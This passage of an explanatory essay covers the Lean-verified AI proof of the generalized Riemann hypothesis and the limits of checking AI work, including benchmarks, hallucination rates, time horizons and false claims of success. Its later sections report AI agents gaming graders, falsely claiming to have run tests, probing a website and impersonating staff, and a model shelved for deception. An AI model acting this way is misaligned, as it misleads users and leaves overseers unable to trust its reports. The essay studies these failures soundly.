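On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a much shorter rewrite that proves exactly the same five theorems. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition is roughly 1/230 the length of the original, so most of the original's length was not needed for the argument.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks done at the University of Waterloo on both proofs. The original passed all of Michael Rubinstein's checks. He had compiled every file, listed the axioms, rerun Lean's kernel on every file, and used nanoda to check the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

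The compact edition was short enough for the strictest test. Comparator confirmed the five statements, and six kernels accepted the proof: the ordinary and paranoid builds of Lean's own kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The run took five hours. Rubinstein's computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, which leaves a small gap in that run, but Sutherland repeated the test inside the sandbox with the same result. The two proofs have identical theorem statements, so anyone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true no longer needs the 17-million-line version.

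### Why nobody had to read the code

Reading the original at ten lines a minute, eight hours a day, would take almost ten years. The compact edition would take about 16 days at that speed, though nobody could follow Lean code this difficult so quickly.

Readers can skip the code because it could mislead them only in a few ways, and the checks covered each of them.

| Possible problem | Protection |
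|---|---|
| A false axiom or an unfinished proof | The list of axioms |
| A changed definition of the zeta function | Comparison with Mathlib's statement |
| A proof that exploits a bug in a kernel | Several kernels, including two with consistency proofs |
| Code that interferes with the checker | An exported proof file, which contains no program to run |

These checks need to be strict because many people have wrongly claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one claim in 1,000 is right and that reviewers accept every right one. If they also accept 1% of the wrong ones, the precision formula in the first section gives an accepted claim only about a 9% chance of being right. If they accept only one wrong claim in a million, the chance is 99.9%. Nobody has measured the false acceptance rate of a full Lean certification, but a wrong proof would have to get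 past several separately written programs that all check it against the same few-line theorem statement.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and relies only on a function that experts had already reviewed, while the classification of finite simple groups relies on thousands of lines of unreviewed definitions.

This confidence applies only to the final theorems. The archive contains hundreds of thousands of lemmas, and one of them could have the name of a well-known theorem but state something weaker. The final proof would still be valid, because Lean uses what the lemma states, not its name. But anyone who wants to reuse a lemma has to read its statement and definitions first.

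### Masullo's 940-page draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil published Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalized hypothesis in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, stressed that it was "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, had been reading it closely for months and had given extensive feedback. Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. They had planned to spend another year polishing the draft before announcing it.

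According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. Such reports are weak evidence by themselves. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) did not take them at face value, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix.

Lean provided much better evidence. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their AI coding agents formalized the draft and found that 293 of its statements were false as printed. Seven of the 50 *Annals of Mathematics* theorems in the first section were also false as printed, nearly always because of a trivial omission, so the 293 false statements are less damning than they sound. The more serious finding was that Masullo's whole claim rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis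 itself.

Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis implies that this step is true, since the two are equivalent. But a proof can't assume something equivalent to its conclusion, so without a separate argument for that step, the draft only restates the problem. It may still contain useful ideas.

Vakil released the draft a year early, before Conrad had finished with it, so this is not a fair test of human refereeing. Even so, after months of reading, a leading expert was hopeful about a proof with a central gap. Readers could understand each of Masullo's pages and still be wrong about whether the argument worked, whereas the checks established that Alpöge's code worked before anyone could explain it.

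### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof should be something mathematicians can understand and share. In their view, proofs have a special status because they give "non-testimonial" reasons for belief, meaning that a person can in principle check a proof without taking anyone's word for it. They also warn that formal proofs are "no panacea for error".

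De Toffoli and Duede (2026) had developed the distinction between logical and intelligible proofs two months earlier, in response to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. In *After Math*, they describe logical proofs as ones a machine can check and intelligible proofs as ones that explain why something is true. In the past the two usually came together, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first grasping its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede grant that a Lean proof "secures certainty", but call the result an answer and not yet a solution.

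The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected Alpöge's proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. But he also wrote, in a line Torres quotes, that "mathematicians of course won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean", and he thinks distilling the ideas will take years. The Lean and Mathlib communities also look forward to people explaining the proof. The two sides largely agree that the hypothesis is true and that nobody yet understands why, but they disagree about how much the proof is worth without that understanding.

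For someone who wants to use the theorem, it is worth a great deal. Thousands of published results begin by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the versions Alpöge proved no longer depend on an open conjecture. One example is Robin's inequality, which limits the sum of a number's divisors. For every n above 5,040, that sum is less than

e^γ × n × ln(ln n),

where e^γ is about 1.781. The divisors of 10,080, for instance, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Mathematicians already knew that this inequality holds for every such n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a formal proof of that link existed. Volunteers joined it to Alpöge's theorem, and the combined proof passed comparator. Nobody had to understand theta lifts or any of the other methods in the 17 million lines. Calling the triumph "empty" ignores this use of a theorem.

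Many papers' results remain conditional, however, because they assume the hypothesis for wider families of functions that Alpöge's Lean theorems do not cover, such as the Dedekind zeta functions of number fields.

De Toffoli and Duede's point about testimony also applies less clearly than it first seems to. Anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and check it with con-leche, which took less than four minutes on Sutherland's machine. That person has to trust the hardware and the checker, but not Alpöge, Anthropic or the people who signed the certification. Very few people could check the written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on their own, and most mathematicians believe it because they trust those who have. Running a program is much more than taking someone's word, though it doesn't show anyone why the theorem is true.

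For someone who wants to prove other theorems or teach the subject, De Toffoli and Duede are largely right. A correct line of Lean doesn't show why its author tried it or which parts of the argument matter. McBurnett quotes Buzzard telling The Register that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. Conrad's objection makes sense for written proofs, because an author's understanding is one of the main protections against error. Here the kernels protected against error, and keeping the code private would have delayed efforts to understand it.

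### Digesting the proof

Terence Tao puts this work at the centre of the matter. On 20 November Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were:

- A proof that the Euler equations can blow up without an external force came first, because it had a readable paper.
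- A proof of the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations came next. It settles the question that OpenAI's September proof had left open, and its strategy is clear, but the paper still needs a proper rewrite.
- The generalized Riemann hypothesis came last, because it existed only in Lean.

All three results have Lean proofs, so the ranking measures how well people understand them, not how certain the results are. McBurnett quotes a lecture from that summer in which Tao said "the most valuable part of the entire process" is when a theorem finally gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

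Tao had also warned in early September, with Navier–Stokes in mind, that an AI-generated solution might make a problem less useful as a source of further advances. The work that followed Alpöge's announcement gives some reason to hope that this won't happen with the Riemann hypothesis. Besides the shorter Lean proof, people used AI to produce a 45-page outline and a readable 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes without proof. Within ten days, the company Axiom extended the method to some families of number fields, though its result still depends on three published theorems that it has not formalized.

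Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, is an attempt to present the proof in the style of classical number theory. Its 22 November version still relied on thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proved outright. At that point, a reader could use con-leche to find out in minutes whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, but the only complete proof to read was the Lean code.

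## Work that no proof checker covers

Readers can trust a mathematical proof when its statement is short enough to read and a computer has checked every step. Most of the work that people give to reasoning models can't be checked this way. Nobody can state in Lean what makes a market analysis sound or a research plan worth funding, so a proof checker has nothing to check. A model's record in mathematics is a reason to trust it on such work only if its reliability carries over.

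There is good reason to doubt that progress in mathematics and programming carries over fully to work that is harder to check. Companies improve these models through reinforcement learning, which is easiest to apply where a computer can quickly check whether a program runs or a final answer is right. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

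METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has seen the same weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Epoch AI's test of its own work

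The most detailed evidence comes from a test that Epoch AI built from its employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its staff on any task.

An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that each task has a rubric, a list of things an employee's work would have to get right. The score is the share of those items that the output meets, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. People graded the outputs by hand.

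| Model | Round (2026) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 65% |

The 17-point gap in November is surprising because the two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Benchmarks mostly use tasks that are easy to grade, so two models can get similar scores and still differ a lot in work that needs judgement.

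Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of the index. Its October scores on Epoch's tasks were no better than Fable 5.1's, so its lead in mathematics gave it no visible advantage there.

This is a small set of tasks from one research group, and other tests rank the models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as law, biology and chip design, although Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Epoch's result is therefore better evidence of how far benchmark scores carry over to other tasks than of which model is best.

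A score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is usable. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every October output if a person had submitted it. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time, it meets all ten only about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14).

A test by the firm Artificial Analysis shows this effect. The test's projects come with thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model tested, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

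Some of the models' faults in Epoch's test were ordinary mistakes followed by bad judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

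In November the models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. A report with these faults may contain no false sentences. Mollick (2026) similarly finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder to notice.

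The models did better at clearly defined work. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. But models preferred their own output to better work by people, so they could not have replaced Epoch's human graders. AI graders of written proofs have similar faults. In mathematics, a reference solution can correct some of these faults, but an open-ended research task has no reference solution.

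The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Fable 5 a success rate of 15.8%. The best agent at the benchmark's release, eight months earlier according to The Decoder, managed 2.5%. At that rate of improvement, today's low scores are a poor guide to what models will manage in a year or two.

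### How often models guess

A factual question has a right answer, but someone who needs to ask it usually can't tell whether the reply is right. It matters a great deal, then, whether a model admits that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers).

When GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining. This rate isn't the share of all its answers that were wrong, because the denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly.

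The first two columns below give results that Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026. The other two apply these rates to an invented case in which every model gets exactly half of 1,000 questions right.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, if 500 of 1,000 are right | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | 295 | 63% |
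| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | 250 | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | 55 | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 20 | 96% |

The last column is precision, which also depends on how much a model knows. If it gets a share c of all questions right and has a hallucination rate h, then

precision = c / (c + h(1 − c)).

A model that knew 90% of the answers and guessed at Astra's rate on the rest would have a precision of 94%, while one that knew only 20% and guessed at Gemini 4 Carbon's much lower rate would have a precision of 69%. So the hallucination rate measures how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, and a reader also needs the model's accuracy to know how often its answers are wrong.

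The differences between the models are still large, and general ability doesn't fully explain them. In October, Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, just behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mantell and Stewart. Opus 5.5 guessed 50% of the time when it lacked the right answer, while Argon guessed 4% of the time. A strong model can evidently learn to decline when it lacks the answer, but a high benchmark score isn't evidence that a model has learned to do so.

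### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR uses a measure called the time horizon to summarise what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The hours refer to human work, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task, or fail at it, in minutes.

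The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Single estimates can be very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few very long tasks at the time and had often estimated, rather than measured, how long they took people.

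The horizon at 50% success is a sensible way to compare models, but few people would delegate work to an assistant who failed half the time. METR also calculates the horizon at 80% success, which is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

Higher standards shorten the horizon further. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to success rates, using the logarithm of task length. On that curve, the odds of success at the 80% horizon are 4 to 1, and at a 99% horizon they would be 99 to 1. GPT-5's horizon shrinks by a factor of 137/25 ≈ 5.5 between 50% and 80%, so between 50% and 99% it would shrink by

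5.5^(ln 99 / ln 4) ≈ 280,

which leaves about 30 seconds. This extends the curve well past the range where anyone should rely on it, and GPT-5 is now an old model. But it shows why a model can have an impressive time horizon and still need checking on small jobs.

Real work seems to be harder than METR's tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's staff give its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents complete 46% of them. The 50% horizon on that work is therefore probably a few hours at most, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks.

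The gap looks even wider at 80%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a projected 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with internal data from OpenAI and Google. He finds the projection is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

Those ratios need some caution, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. Naam's figure comes from converting scores on Epoch's index into time horizons. Staff may also delegate tasks that turn out to be impossible, an objection Naam's article discusses. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would be short however capable it was. The 46% figure, which doesn't depend on any conversion, is better evidence that horizons on checkable tasks overstate what agents can do in everyday research.

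Success also varies widely within a single company's work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. An average horizon doesn't show this variation, so a user learns more from a model's record on the particular kind of task.

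### Mistakes, cheating and false claims of success

GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty settings for a discovery, but Epoch's account gives no evidence that it was trying to deceive anyone. Other wrong outputs come from a model that has found a way to get a good grade without doing the task, like the agent described earlier that filled its output with complicated code until the grader approved it. In the worst case, a model gives the user false information that its own records contradict, such as claiming to have run a test that it didn't run.

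Honest mistakes call for different protection than errors from a model that has learned to satisfy a particular check. A second check will often catch an honest mistake that the first one missed, because honest mistakes aren't concentrated in the first check's gaps. A model that has learned to satisfy a check will make errors exactly where that check has gaps, as in the false Collatz disproof. The finished output may look the same in both cases, so investigators need to see how the model produced it.

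When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. This method depends on the written reasoning, which may not match the computation behind an answer.

The problem hasn't gone away as models have improved. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks in the tests.

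OpenAI's decision is evidence that such tests can stop a release, and that further training can make a model less trustworthy in a way nobody could have seen from its mathematics scores. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the 59% hallucination rate, so a model can evidently meet its developer's standards for release and still guess very often.

Agents can also break rules outside a company's own tests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about three events in October 2026, in which AI agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during another organisation's alignment evaluation. The agents did not access any private data, but the impersonation is hard to explain as an honest mistake.

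For everyday users, the most common form of this problem is an agent that says it has finished when it hasn't. Published rates of such false claims can be hard to compare because they may use different denominators. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, completes 800, reports failure on 150 and falsely reports success on 50. Its rate of false claims is 5% of all tasks, or 25% of the tasks it didn't complete.

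| Share of | Calculation | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 50/1,000 | 5% |
| Failed tasks | 50/200 | 25% |
| Claims of success | 50/850 | 5.9% |

When an agent reports that a task is done, the user needs the last figure, the share of such claims that are false. It can rise sharply on harder work even if the agent is no less honest. If the agent completed only 400 of the 1,000 tasks and still hid 25% of its failures, it would make 150 false claims of success and 400 true ones, so 27% of its claims would be false.

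In the second round of First Proof, the equivalent figure was 50% (17 of 34 solutions). OpenAI's 46% completion rate isn't enough to answer this question for its research agents, because a user also needs to know how many of the other 54% ended with an honest report of failure.

### Partial substitutes for proof

Software tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones, come closest to a proof checker. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, where success is easy to score. But tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. A program that fails on 1% of inputs would still pass 300 random tests about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a fault that appears only in rare conditions could go undetected through far more. A model can also write code to fit the tests it sees,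 so it helps to keep some hidden.

For research results, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents had to invent a new way to train models. The agents' methods were compared with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. Because performance is measurable, nobody had to judge the agents' ideas by how convincing they sounded. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In the article's subtitle, Owen and Bye warn that AI "will claim otherwise".

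Repeating an experiment exactly can reproduce its mistakes. Anyone who reran GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment with the same output limit would probably have found the same empty runs and might have taken them as confirmation. Raising the limit would have exposed the fault. Replication is therefore much stronger when someone else rebuilds the experiment, as Filippo Valsorda did with the search for the elliptic-curve seeds, and varies the settings.

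Checking sources takes less effort and expertise. It can expose a made-up citation, such as the one to Larry Guth's paper that ChatGPT gave in First Proof, and it works just as well for quotations and statistics. But while it can reveal invented or distorted evidence, it can't show that evidence is missing. It would not have caught the models in Epoch's test that overlooked the main finding, since every statement they included might have had a good source.

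A second AI model can look for omissions, which seems to help improve drafts. In the Remote Labor Index, a second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. People still judged about 84% of Fable 5's projects to be worse than the professional's version, so the critic did not remove the need for human judgement.

Models can also reduce the need for checking by declining to answer when they are unsure. This works best if their confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A scoring rule can encourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and a blank earns nothing, then guessing with a probability p of being right earns on average

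p − k(1 − p),

which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 4 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 80% sure.

Gemini 4 Argon's 4% hallucination rate shows that a leading model can abstain on factual questions. Penalties for wrong answers don't guarantee abstention on their own, since GPT-6 Astra seems to have submitted three wrong proofs in First Proof's third round despite losing points for them. A model that abstains too readily also withholds answers it could have got right. A useful report on abstention therefore gives both the share of questions answered and the share of those answers that were right.

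Unlike a proof checker applied to a formal statement, none of these methods covers every input or every kind of error. But people can justifiably trust a model on a narrow task after checking many of its results. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. Anyone who knows the data can spot a bad chart by looking at it.
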